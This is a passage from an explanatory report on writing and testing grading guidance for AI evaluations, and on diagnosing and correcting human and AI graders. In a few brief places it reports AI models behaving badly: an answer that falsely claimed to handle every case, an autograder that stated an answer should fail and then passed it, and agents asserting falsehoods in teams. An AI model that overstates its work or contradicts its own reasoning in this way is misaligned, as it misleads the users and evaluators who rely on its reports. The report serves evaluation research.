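| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |
| All criteria | 2,793 | 21.5% |

The figure for critical analysis is the most useful because it is based on 171 criteria, each applied to three reports. It also fits the HealthBench data, in which physicians disagreed more often under criteria that required a value judgment. With a criterion such as "critically discusses the method's limitations", each grader must decide what counts as critical and how many limitations are enough. Graders have less to decide if the criterion is reworded as "names at least two limitations and says how each could affect the results".

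The figure for quantities comes from only ten criteria. Even if the 30 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 54%. The figure is still a useful warning that including a number doesn't make a criterion precise. If the guidance says "about 40%", one grader may accept 35% and another may not, so the writer should state the acceptable range.

Differences between the two models also explain some of the disagreement. In 75% of their disagreements, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude did not, so Gemini was generally more lenient. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that their analysis doesn't show that rewriting any of the criteria would help.

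### The petunia case

Sometimes a requirement is clearly worded but may not belong in the guidance at all. Pencharz and colleagues describe such a case from the UK AI Security Institute. They asked AI systems for detailed instructions for making petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants. A good solution modifies the DNA in the plant's chloroplasts, because petunias inherit chloroplasts from the mother, not through pollen.

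An autograder marked each solution from 0 to 10 using guidance written by experts. To earn a mark, a solution had to meet every requirement for that mark and for all the lower ones. The autograder graded each solution ten times, and the Institute took the median. A score of 5 or more counted as "feasible", and 86% of the solutions from o1-preview, an OpenAI model released in 2024, reached it.

For each task, the Institute has two experts check a few randomly chosen solutions that the autograder called feasible. In the petunia task, the experts gave lower marks than the autograder to more than 70% of the solutions they checked. A common reason was that the guidance required a solution to name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the chloroplast, but many solutions referred only to a generic one. The autograder tended to accept these solutions, while the experts marked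 them down because they followed the guidance closely and didn't use their own discretion.

Pencharz and colleagues suggest two possible repairs:

- If the experts agree that a solution doesn't need to name the vector, delete the requirement.
- If the experts insist that the name is essential, keep the requirement and add that a generic vector is incorrect.

Either deleting the requirement or spelling it out should narrow the gap between the experts' marks and the autograder's, so testers can't use the level of agreement to choose between the two repairs. Deleting it would raise the experts' marks, and the AI systems would keep most of their high scores. Spelling it out would lower the autograder's marks, and the systems would look less capable.

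The score is meant to reflect how likely the instructions are to work, so the choice should depend on whether leaving out the name makes failure more likely. The experts' marks don't show whether it does, because the experts were applying the rule whether or not they agreed with it, so somebody has to ask them separately. Pencharz and colleagues add that testers should consider how much detail a human expert would give in reply to such a broad request.

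In the petunia case, experts disagreed with an autograder, which was wrong by the letter of the guidance. The case doesn't show that experts read the guidance differently from each other, and Pencharz and colleagues don't report how often the two experts agreed.

The Thai bar examiners had a similar dispute, but between people. In one contested answer that Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe, the candidate explained the deciding legal exception without citing its section number, and the three examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. The Bar Council likewise has to decide whether the missing section number matters, but its regulation doesn't cover this, so none of the examiners had broken a rule.

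### The cost of detail

Every edit that settles a dispute makes the guidance longer, and the revised houseplant guidance is already more than twice as long as the original. Longer guidance takes more time to read and gives graders more to forget. It can also lead graders to mark down good answers that its writer didn't foresee. Pencharz and colleagues say that experts currently have to spend a lot of time listing every valid approach to a task, because the autograder will give a low mark to any approach they leave out.

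*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that bad guidance can mislead careful people. Two experienced annotators each judged which of two AI answers was better in the same 100 cases, using guidance written either by people or by Google's language model, Gemini. Their choices matched the established preference 92% of the time with the human-written guidance and 61% of the time with Gemini's. Guessing would have matched it about 50% of the time. Because the annotators and the cases were the same, the annotators' ability can't explain the difference.

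The gap is probably larger than it would be for ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues chose hard cases, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. For the human-written guidance, two people also drafted each set of criteria independently, and a senior reviewer combined the drafts and removed anything ambiguous or unnecessary. Newer models may write better guidance.

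Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy in this test and didn't report how often the two annotators agreed. If 92% is the average for the two, they must have agreed on at least 84% of cases. At 61%, they could have agreed on anything from 22% to 100% of cases. If they agreed on 100%, they would have chosen the same wrong answer 39 times.

Other examples from *RubricBench* show how extra rules cause such mistakes. One user asked for a program that would translate every database query from one language into another, which isn't realistic. The human-written guidance rewarded an answer that said so and handled a limited set of queries. The model-written guidance required particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned, treated "all cases" as a literal requirement, and favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything. Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30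 years but didn't give an interest rate. The human-written guidance rewarded asking for the rate, while the model-written guidance rewarded assuming 3% and calculating the result.

Zhang and colleagues also had a language model rate individual rules for how rigid and how necessary they were. Rules that were rigid but unnecessary made up 13.7% of the model-written guidance and 8.4% of the human-written guidance, so testers should look for them in both.

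Extra criteria seem to help when each one covers something that matters. When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash two of the human-written criteria for each case, it chose the better answer 75% of the time, compared with 85% when they gave it eight.

Adding detail for its own sake can make guidance worse. In *ResearchRubrics*, having a language model expand human-written criteria with qualifiers and examples lowered agreement between autograders and people by 15% to 20%, probably because the additions changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), which builds guidance from experts' comments on drafts, found a milder trade-off, in which repeated refinement covered more of what experts cared about but also added excessive or inappropriate criteria in some fields.

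A sentence is worth adding only if it would have settled a disagreement that graders actually had, or would prevent a serious error. Where possible, it should state a principle, with any list serving as examples. Unlike a list of three acceptable treatments, the principle "The soil below the surface would be dry by the next watering" covers treatments that nobody thought of. Stating a principle is even more important with the Institute's sample autograder prompt, which describes the guidance as exhaustive, because a grader who takes that literally will treat every list as complete.

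### Rounds of revision

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report that the Institute typically revises a set of questions over two or three rounds before finalising it. In each round, people or AI systems answer the questions, and staff then review the questions and guidance together. The petunia task and others like it needed several rounds of changes to the guidance and the autograder's prompt, and little of that work carried over to new tasks. Even finished guidance may need revising later, because newer AI systems write more detailed answers that raise points nobody had considered.

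Testers should try each new version of the guidance on answers that the graders haven't seen. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators marked 120 recordings of AI agents at work, using a guideline fixed in advance. They agreed 65% of the time on one criterion, and 74% when they marked the same recordings on it again after a recalibration. Agreement can evidently rise when people mark the same material again, even if nobody has improved the wording.

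Regrading only the disputed answers is even more misleading. For *MindTailor* (2026), a system that offers emotional support, the researchers added clearer descriptions and examples to their guidance after five evaluators had agreed poorly. They then chose the answers with the widest spread of scores and had them rescored, mostly by the evaluators whose scores were furthest from the median. The final intraclass correlation was .645, but it would probably have risen even with the old guidance, because extreme scores tend to move towards the middle when people rescore the same answers.

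Fresh answers avoid these problems, but overall agreement is an imprecise test of an edit. If two graders agree on 70% of 50 answers under the old wording and 80% of 50 new answers under the revised wording, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 27. Detecting a ten-point improvement reliably would take roughly 290 answers under each version.

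A targeted test needs far fewer answers. If the graders used to disagree on half of the answers that said "hold off for a while", testers can collect ten new answers with similar advice and have the graders mark them under the revised guidance. If the edit had made no difference, the graders would agree on all ten only about once in 1,000 such tests. At least one grader should be new to the project, because those who discussed the old dispute may rely on their memory of how it ended instead of the new sentence. A successful test shows that the graders now read the sentence alike, but not that their grades are right. When Han and Kim rewrote the most disputed criteria for news summaries, autograders agreed more with each other but no better with human experts.

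## Checking whether higher agreement means better grading

Suppose a tester wants to end disputes about soil, and rewrites the houseplant guidance so that an answer is correct if it lists at least three possible causes of yellow leaves. Two gardeners will almost always give the same mark, because they only have to count the causes. But the new guidance passes a reply that lists overwatering, poor light and old age without saying which is likely, and fails one that correctly blames overwatering and explains when to water again.

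The marks have become more reliable but less valid. *Reliability* means that an answer gets the same mark whoever grades it. *Validity* means that the mark measures what the tester wanted it to measure. Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation all measure reliability, so checking validity requires information from outside the marks.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a reliable but invalid grader to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They had seven autograders judge whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the style or layout, while others changed what was claimed, and human annotators decided which were which. The cut-offs were chosen so that the autograders ignored at least 90% of the style and layout edits. The autograders' verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of those edits, so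 they would have scored well on a test of consistency alone. But their verdicts changed after only 31.9% of the edits to what was claimed. They were better at noticing when an edit made a claim cover more cases ("in all basins" instead of "in this basin") than when it made the claim more confident.

A consistent mistake can also favour one AI system over another. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study meant to count the falsehoods asserted by AI agents working in teams. The autograder's question covered any statement that conflicted with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's error. A team whose members reported more of each other's errors would therefore look less truthful. The fault recurred when the researchers used three capable language models and scored their labels the same way, so a better grader would not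 have fixed it.

Medical schools have long worried about a similar problem with checklists. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, found that checklist scores in practical clinical exams did not rise with expertise. Later research has been more favorable to checklists. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of doctors performing heart scans, agreement between raters was .95 for a checklist and .61 for overall impressions. Checklist scores also rose with expertise, from a median of 110 for interns to 264 for residents and 307 for consultants. The researchers had to compare scores with the doctors' level of training to show this, because raters can agree closely on scores that don't reflect expertise.

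Agreement and accuracy can improve together. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes an experiment in which people compared pairs of pupils' short answers instead of grading each answer separately. Agreement (alpha) rose from .66 to .80, and accuracy rose by 13%. The researchers could tell that the grading had improved because they measured accuracy as well as agreement.

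### Rewriting disputed clauses without human labels

Han and Kim tested whether removing disagreement is enough to make grading more accurate. They used three datasets that already had human marks: SummEval, which contains summaries of news articles, part of HealthBench, and USR, which contains replies in conversations. Five autograders from three companies did the grading, and Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the five, edited the guidance. The procedure had four steps:

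1. The editor split the guidance into separate clauses, 75 in all.
2. The autograders marked a fifth of the material clause by clause and gave short reasons.
3. For each quality under assessment, such as coherence, a fixed rule picked the clauses that caused the most disagreement, up to five and never more than half of them.
4. The editor rewrote each of those clauses once, after reading the disputed items and the autograders' reasons. Where possible, it added examples that all five autograders had passed or failed.

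The autograders then marked the other four fifths of the material under six versions of the guidance, which brought the total to 129,770 requests. One version was a control, in which the editor gave the same treatment to an equal number of randomly chosen clauses that the rule had not picked. At no point did the editor see any human marks. Han and Kim used those only to check the results:

| | Alpha, compared with the original guidance | Alpha, compared with editing other clauses | Agreement with people, compared with the original guidance |
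|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

Before the experiment, Han and Kim decided to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero. Only the two SummEval figures qualified. On that dataset, editing other clauses in the same way had very little effect, so the autograders' disagreements did show where the wording was unclear.

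Yet the autograders agreed no more with the three experts who had rated the summaries. The last column uses a different measure for each dataset, and for SummEval it is Kendall's tau. The 95% confidence interval for the change in tau runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a large improvement is unlikely. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly higher after edits to the other clauses than after edits to the disputed ones, but each of these differences could be due to chance.

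The results for HealthBench and USR are harder to interpret. The HealthBench edits affected only a small share of the items and included no examples, because none of the five clauses had suitable ones. On USR, the autograders already agreed fairly well about several qualities, which left less room for improvement.

Han and Kim suggest that the editor may have settled on a reading that the human raters didn't share. For example, suppose two gardeners mark 100 answers, and 20 of these depend on whether a dry surface counts as dry soil. One gardener accepts a dry surface, the other doesn't, and they mark everything else correctly. They agree on 80% of the answers, and their marks are right 90% of the time on average. If an editor then writes one of the two readings into the guidance and both gardeners follow it, agreement rises to 100% whichever reading is correct. Accuracy rises to 100% if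 the editor chose correctly and falls to 80% if not.

Another possible reason is that the rewritten clauses led all five autograders to make the same errors. Han and Kim compared the human ratings of the summaries with the average of the five autograders' scores, and averaging doesn't cancel shared errors. The average would then have lost some of its advantage over individual scores, even if each autograder had become a little more accurate.

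A preliminary check in the same study caught a mistake that a comparison between graders could have missed. Han and Kim wrote 30 items that were obviously good or bad and had every autograder mark them. One HealthBench criterion fails an answer for asking the user for more information, but two autograders passed a reply that consisted entirely of questions. One of them correctly explained that such a reply should fail, then marked the criterion as met. The two agreed with each other perfectly, and the researchers could see the error only because they knew the right mark in advance.

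### What carries over to human graders

The editor in this experiment read the autograders' reasons, so a lack of reasons can't explain the result. Reasons show how a grader understood a clause but not what its author meant, and nobody asked the author. Testers who work with human experts can ask the guidance's author what a sentence should require, then ask the experts whether that requirement makes sense. In the petunia case, for example, an expert could say whether leaving the vector unnamed makes the instructions more likely to fail. That would give the editor a reason to prefer one reading. The experiment doesn't show that rewriting fails when the editor has this kind of information.

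It does count against rewriting the guidance until the graders agree and then stopping. Human experts could make this mistake as easily as autograders, and testers might find it harder to notice. Han and Kim could compare their autograders with existing expert ratings, but when the graders are the experts, there is usually no better set of marks to compare them with.

Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what the clauses should say. For expert grading, testers could have the guidance's author mark about a dozen borderline answers and explain the marks before anyone rewrites it. If graders using the revised wording mark those answers differently, either the editor has changed the meaning or the author needs to reconsider it.

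### Errors that no criterion covers

Graders can agree on every criterion and still give full marks to a dangerous answer if none of the criteria covers the danger. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in three medical tests, including HealthBench. They took answers from o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, and had another language model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed warning. An autograder then scored the original and altered answers separately against the test's criteria.

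The most common result in all three tests was a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the original HealthBench answers won 59.9% of the comparisons. A result of 50% would mean the scores couldn't distinguish the two versions. The figure for HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's eleven, was close to 50%.

Most of the errors were serious. Twelve reviewers, mainly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. They agreed strongly that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds could do this, but the criteria were especially poor at catching these errors.

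Better graders would not have solved the problem, because ties depended more on whether a criterion named the specific fact the error had altered. When Farrow and colleagues had two other autograders score 2,039 of the pairs, ties were still the most common result. In a separate experiment with very detailed criteria, removing those that checked specific facts raised the share of ties on the hardest errors from 3.6% to 39%.

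Autograders did the scoring, so the study doesn't show that physicians would overlook the errors. But a physician who noticed a hundredfold overdose and followed the criteria strictly might have no way to lower the score. This is another reason to let experts flag answers they believe deserve a different mark.

Farrow and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was to add a criterion for each known type of error. This helped a good deal with some types, such as invented evidence, where it caught 90.6% of cases. But it also led the autograder to reject some genuine studies, and it works only for errors that somebody has thought of. The second was to check each claim in an answer against search results. This caught about 78% of the errors in 380 pairs that had tied, but it also flagged unsupported claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the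 flags may have been justified.

### Strong correlations with unreliable experts

Testers often judge new graders, human or automatic, by how well their marks match those of established experts. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) shows how this can mislead when the experts' own marks are unreliable. The data come from a study of mathematics lessons in about 300 American fourth- and fifth-grade classrooms. The 63 raters had backgrounds in mathematics, passed a certification exam and attended regular meetings to keep their standards aligned. They still agreed poorly, with correlations between two raters ranging from .19 to .47 across 13 aspects of teaching.

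Hardy trained a group of language models on transcripts of the lessons and the experts' ratings. On lessons the models had not seen, their ratings correlated with a randomly chosen expert's at .33 to .57. The models agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other on all 13 aspects, which would make them better than human by the usual standards.

Hardy then used generalizability theory to estimate how much of the variation in ratings came from lasting differences between teachers. For the quality of teachers' explanations, the share was .15 for the human raters and zero for the models. The models had apparently learned patterns of speech that go with high scores, without measuring how well a teacher explains things. The human share is also low, perhaps partly because the same teacher explains things better in some lessons than in others.

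Hardy also found racial bias in both human and model ratings. On the aspect with the weakest agreement between human raters, all the trained models were biased against Black teachers. A bias that graders share doesn't lower their agreement, and may even raise it. To find it, Hardy had to estimate each lesson's true quality and check whether raters scored Black and White teachers differently for lessons of the same quality.

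### A test for revised guidance

Testers can find out whether a revision has improved the grading by running a small experiment in which graders mark the same new answers under the old and the revised guidance. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that a reliability figure that seems to describe the grader may describe the set of answers. If each version of the guidance were tested on a different set, alpha could rise merely because the second set varied more in quality.

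Each version needs its own graders, assigned at random, because someone who has read the new wording can't forget it when returning to the old. None of them should have helped with the revision, or they may grade from their memory of the discussion. An explicit new rule doesn't guarantee agreement. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* introduced a decision rule to make the annotators more consistent, but they still disagreed about whether a text expressed stigma or described someone's experience of it, and the researchers revised the guidelines again.

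If testers can afford a third group, its guidance should include equally long clarifications of criteria that nobody had disputed. Huynh and colleagues found that adding examples and context often brings autograders closer to people, so a revision might help even if it doesn't address the cause of the dispute. The third group shows whether the editor's choice of clauses mattered. Testers could make this comparison more cheaply with autograders, since all the marking in Han and Kim's main experiment cost $237, but people might respond differently.

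The last requirement is a check that doesn't depend on the graders' opinions. Some answers contain facts that testers can verify, such as a maximum dose. For a few others, a laboratory may be able to try the recommended method. Thomas and colleagues suggest comparing marks with results on a related test. When trainee tutors answered open and multiple-choice questions about the same skill, their multiple-choice scores correlated at .42 with human marks for the open answers. This correlation is modest, so it is useful only as supporting evidence.

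Planted errors are usually the most practical check. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), legal experts judged whether a cited source supported a legal claim, and the researchers had deliberately corrupted some of the citations. They reported how often each expert gave the expected verdict separately from how often the experts agreed with each other. Testers should also include harmless changes, as Chen and colleagues did, because a grader who fails everything will catch every planted error. For the houseplant, the changes might be:

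| Change to the answer | Should the mark change? |
|---|---|
| "Hold off for a week or two" becomes "Don't water it for a week or two" | No |
| The same advice appears as a bulleted list | No |
| "Hold off for a week or two" becomes "Hold off for a day or two" | Yes |
| "Repot it in dry compost" becomes "Repot it in wet compost" | Yes |

Graders should see the original and the altered answer in separate sessions, or the change will stand out. Experts who aren't grading should first confirm that each planted error matters and that the originals are sound. In Farrow and colleagues' study, the two reviewers disagreed on 31% of the pairs about whether the error would affect the patient's care, so this check is necessary.

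A small version of the test might have three graders for each version of the guidance and 60 answers, 20 of them with a planted error. At five minutes an answer, this takes 30 hours of expert time, or 45 with the third group. Suppose the graders catch 50% of the errors with the old guidance and 80% with the new. If each group's 60 decisions about the planted errors (three graders judging 20 errors) were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about 14 to 46 percentage points. The real uncertainty is greater because all three graders can miss the same well-hidden error.

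Testers can then read the two results together:

| Agreement | Outside check | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Improves | The edit settled the dispute correctly | Adopt the revision |
| Rises | Doesn't improve | The graders now share a reading that may be wrong | Ask the author what the criterion should require |
| Doesn't rise | Improves | The edit corrected a mistake that the graders had shared | Adopt the revision and look for the cause of the remaining disputes |
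| Doesn't rise | Doesn't improve | The edit missed the cause | Go back to the graders' reasons |

Sometimes a fall in agreement is worth accepting. If the tester replaced "lists at least three possible causes" with "names the most likely cause", the gardeners would disagree again, but their marks would depend on whether the diagnosis was right.

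## Retraining, correcting or replacing a grader

Even with sound guidance, one grader's marks may differ from the others'. Suppose Ben gives answers about houseplants an average of 5 out of 10, while the other gardeners give them 7. Testers could keep his marks, adjust them, retrain him or replace him. The right choice depends on why his marks are lower.

### Checks before blaming the grader

Ben may have been given worse answers to mark. To find out, testers should compare his marks with other people's on the same answers. If Ben and Ana both average 5 on the 20 answers they both marked, his low average comes from the rest of his batch. If nobody else has marked any of the answers in his batch, another gardener can mark a sample of them.

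The grader may also have worked from an old version of the guidance. This is the most likely explanation if the gap first appeared on the day that testers changed a sentence in the guidance, and it is easy to confirm if the grading form records the version with every mark.

Finally, a coder should read a sample of Ben's reasons without knowing whose they are. The sample should include answers on which Ben agreed with the others, because reading only his disputes would make him look worse than he is. If his reasons fit the guidance and the answers, the other graders may need correcting instead. Recalculating agreement without Ben can't reveal this. Removing outliers may also achieve little, as it did with HealthBench's physicians.

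### Five kinds of error

If Ben's marks really are at fault, the pattern of his errors helps to identify the remedy:

| Error | Sign in the marks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Severity or leniency | The grader differs from the others by a similar amount, in the same direction, on most shared answers | Adjust the marks |
| Erratic grading | The grader is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and contradicts earlier marks on hidden repeats | Find the cause, retrain the grader and have the answers regraded |
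| Bunching in the middle | The grader gives similar marks to answers that others spread across the scale | Show the grader examples that deserve very high and very low marks |
| Halo effect, when one impression colours every criterion | The grader's marks on separate criteria rise and fall together more than other people's do | Have the grader mark one criterion at a time and quote evidence for each mark |
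| Drift | The gap between the grader and the agreed marks changes over time | Adjust or regrade each period separately, and shorten the sessions |

Bunching hides differences between AI systems. If one system's answers deserve 4 and another's deserve 8, a grader who gives them 5 and 7 halves the gap. Testers can stretch the marks back out, but this also magnifies the grader's errors and can't separate two answers that received the same mark. Bunching may be less common than severity. Sollerman found that mathematics teachers often differed in severity, but only five of 45 pairwise comparisons showed a significant difference in how widely they spread their marks.

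A grader's overall mark can be reasonable even when a halo effect distorts their marks for individual elements. In *Beyond reliability*, a study of people who rated behaviour in simulations, one experienced faculty member rated every element of a poor performance as "poor", while all the other raters found differences between the elements. The researchers concluded that they should exclude this rater, although "poor" was a fair rating for the performance as a whole.

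Graders can also share a halo effect. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed significantly with each other but still showed leniency and halo effects.

If a grader's severity drifts, correcting every score by the grader's average error can make some scores less accurate. Suppose Ben marks correctly in his first session, one mark too low in his second and two too low in his third. On average he is one mark too low, but adding one mark to every score would make the first session's scores one too high and leave the third's one too low. Drift isn't inevitable. A team including Peter Yeates of Keele University had medical examiners score videos online over three weeks, and their accuracy did not decline.

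### How exam boards monitor their examiners

British exam boards have to catch these errors while marking is under way. Examiners must first mark a sample of real answers to the required standard, according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), a guide from England's exam regulator, Ofqual. *Online standardisation of assessors* says examiners should begin by browsing answers without seeing the agreed marks. They then practise marking, and after each attempt they learn the agreed mark and the reasons for it.

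Once live marking starts, most boards mix in seeds, which are answers that senior examiners have already marked. Examiners don't know which answers are seeds, and *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) notes that their marks for seeds don't count towards any candidate's result. An examiner whose marks are too far from the agreed ones may have to stop for retraining, and the board may check and correct that person's earlier marks.

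The rules leave some room for professional opinion. In an example from Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018), senior examiners agree on 6 out of 8 for an answer, and the board accepts anything from 5 to 7. Boards can also stop an examiner from marking just one question. In WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts*, which describes the Welsh exam board's procedure, examiners mark eight seeds for each question before they start, and someone who keeps missing the standard on one question can still mark others. Testers could likewise take a grader off a single criterion.

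A single missed seed is weak evidence of poor grading. Suppose a good grader misses 5% of seeds, meaning their grade falls outside the accepted range, and a poor grader misses 30%. The good grader has a 64% chance of missing at least one seed in 20, so a single miss should lead to no more than a conversation. But the good grader has about an 8% chance of missing three or more, compared with 96% for the poor one.

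As with the answers in a hiring trial, testers should use only seeds whose marks experts independently agree on, and recheck any seed that several graders miss. Answers without an agreed mark can be double marked instead. Tes, a British magazine for teachers, reports that some boards send long essays to two examiners and use the first examiner's mark if the two marks are close enough.

### How much training helps and how long it lasts

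The most promising method is *frame-of-reference training*, in which people rate examples, compare their ratings with experts' and discuss the differences. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) cites two meta-analyses, which found that this training improved accuracy by 0.83 and 0.50 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and 69% by the second.

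Warning graders about patterns such as leniency or bunching is riskier. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that it reduces those patterns but can also make ratings less accurate. This makes sense, because a strict grader told to "be more generous" may raise marks that were already right. Testers should instead show Ben specific answers he marked too low and explain why they deserved more.

Results for medical examiners are less encouraging. Yeates, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability*, ran a randomised trial with 171 examiners from 12 British medical schools. One of two groups spent about 35 minutes scoring two videos of students, reading an expert panel's scores and reasons, and discussing them. Both groups then scored two new videos of the same clinical task.

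The training didn't significantly reduce the differences between examiners, but it helped those whose scores had started far from the group's. On a borderline performance, they ended up 3.02 points out of 27 from the group average, compared with 4.70 for similar examiners without training. Regression to the mean can't explain this difference, because the untrained outliers were equally subject to it. Trained examiners also had about twice the odds of correctly failing a student who fell just short of the standard.

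The trial supports short training for outliers, though it covered only one clinical task and measured the effect immediately after training. The standard was also debatable, because the panel's average for the borderline performance was 15 but its members' scores ranged from 10 to 21.

Nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies and found no consistent pattern:

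| Delay before scoring | What the study tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | A 90-minute workshop, with 21 physicians | No measurable gain in accuracy, and stricter marks |
| 1 month | Two 90-minute online discussions, with 36 physical therapists, half of them trained | More accurate than untrained therapists, both immediately and a month later |
| 2 months | No training, 30 minutes or two and a half hours, with 18 examiners | No significant gain in agreement |

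The training differed as well as the delay, so these results don't show that a benefit appears after a month and then fades. The physical therapists who were already accurate gained nothing, which is another reason to concentrate on outliers. None of the 20 studies examined refresher training, although many institutions require it. Until someone studies it, testers should use seeds to check whether training has worked and whether the effect lasts.

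Longer training isn't always more effective. Yeates and colleagues mention a six-hour programme, spread over three months, that moderately reduced differences between assessors, but Thampy and colleagues found no consistent link between the length of training and its effect.

Training may also help with consistency more than with severity. *Tools for the trade*, a summary of research on exam marking, cites several studies of language examiners in which training made individuals more consistent, and one from 1997 in which retraining didn't change how strict examiners were. But severity is the error that testers can most easily correct without the grader's help.

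### Subtracting a steady severity

Suppose Ben and Chloe each mark five answers that already have agreed marks:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreed mark | 8 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben, plus 2 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Chloe | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Chloe, plus 2 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

Both graders are two marks too low on average. Correcting for this severity by adding 2 to every mark makes all of Ben's marks right. Chloe's average also becomes correct, but her individual marks are still wrong by 2.4 on average, hardly better than the 2.8 before, and she still gives her highest marks to the two worst answers. Adding the same number to every mark can't fix this, because some of her marks need to go up and others down, and you can't tell which from the marks alone.

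Real graders are less steady than Ben, so testers need enough shared answers to estimate severity. If the gap between two graders varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1.5 marks, ten shared answers give the average gap to within about one mark either way, and 50 give it to within about 0.4. So an apparent severity of half a mark on ten answers is not worth correcting.

Correcting scores for differences between examiners can change many results. In the study by Yeates's team that included online scoring, students of the same ability would have averaged from 18.57 to 20.49 out of 27, depending on which group of examiners they faced. Adjusting for these differences changed whether a student passed in up to 16% of cases, depending on the pass mark.

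Adjusting all of a grader's marks by the same amount may not be enough if, for example, the grader is harsh only on weak answers. In *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs*, Homer (2023) attributed 34% of the variance in practical medical exam scores to examiners' severity and a further 7% to differences in how examiners scored performances of different grades. WJEC allows for such differences by adjusting an examiner's marks either across the whole scale or only within a certain range. If neither would work, a senior examiner re-marks the scripts.

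Testers also can't tell from subtraction whose standard is right. If they have no agreed marks and compare Ben only with his colleagues, adding 2 brings him into line with his colleagues, even if those colleagues are all too lenient.

### Careless work, pay and time limits

Before replacing an erratic grader such as Chloe, testers should look at her working conditions. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that large testing companies rely on big pools of trained raters, many of whom are committed to the work long-term. AI developers often hire people for temporary projects, who may be less well trained or less motivated. Their pools may also be smaller, so a few poor graders can do more damage.

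Paying graders per answer can encourage them to rush. If testers pay $10 per answer and expect each to take five minutes, a careful grader earns $120 an hour and someone who skims each answer in two minutes earns $300. Hourly pay removes that incentive, but a quota of answers per hour brings it back. A time limit can make even a conscientious expert rush, because someone who needs seven minutes for a long answer and has only five must leave something out.

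Testers can look for signs of haste in the records. A hurried grader may spend as long on a 100-word answer as on a 400-word one, write shorter and shorter reasons, or miss errors near the end of answers. If most graders do this, the schedule is probably too tight. If only Chloe does, testers can give her a small batch with hourly pay and no time limit, and repeat some answers without telling her. If she becomes consistent, she needed more time, not retraining. If she is still erratic, it is worth retraining her once before replacing her and having someone else regrade her answers.

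### Three AI graders and one outlier

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) shows how much disagreement can come from one AI grader that consistently differs from the others, and why testers might keep that grader. A voice AI system gave an oral exam to two groups of business students at New York University, 36 in late 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. Three language models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5) independently graded each transcript from 0 to 4 on five criteria, quoting evidence for each mark. Each model then received the other two models' marks, reasons and quotations, labelled only as coming from peers, and could revise its own marks. Claude produced the final grade from both rounds.

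| | 2025, before | 2025, after | 2026, before | 2026, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three gave the same mark on a criterion | 29% | 74% | 49% | 86% |
| Krippendorff's alpha for those marks | .52 | .86 | .65 | .90 |
| Gemini's average total above Claude's, out of 20 | 3.25 | 1.08 | 1.97 | 0.38 |

Gemini accounted for nearly all the disagreement that remained after this deliberation. Using only Claude's and GPT-5's marks would have raised the alpha for total marks from .83 to .97 in the first group and from .95 to .99 in the second.

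Ipeirotis and Rizakos kept Gemini anyway. They argue that a lenient grader makes the strict ones defend their deductions with evidence. In one case, a model lowered its problem-framing mark after another model pointed out that the student had never worked through the project's second-order effects. Subtracting a constant from Gemini's marks would have closed the average gap, but it couldn't have corrected an individual mark for a specific reason.

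The increase in agreement doesn't prove that the marks improved. Ipeirotis and Rizakos can't rule out that the models partly moved towards each other's numbers. The instructor's own marks for the 2025 exams were closest to Gemini's, so removing Gemini as the outlier would have removed the grader most like the human expert. The instructor then read the strict models' evidence and accepted most of their lower marks. This supports the lower marks, but the check was informal, and the instructor changed position only after seeing the evidence for one side.

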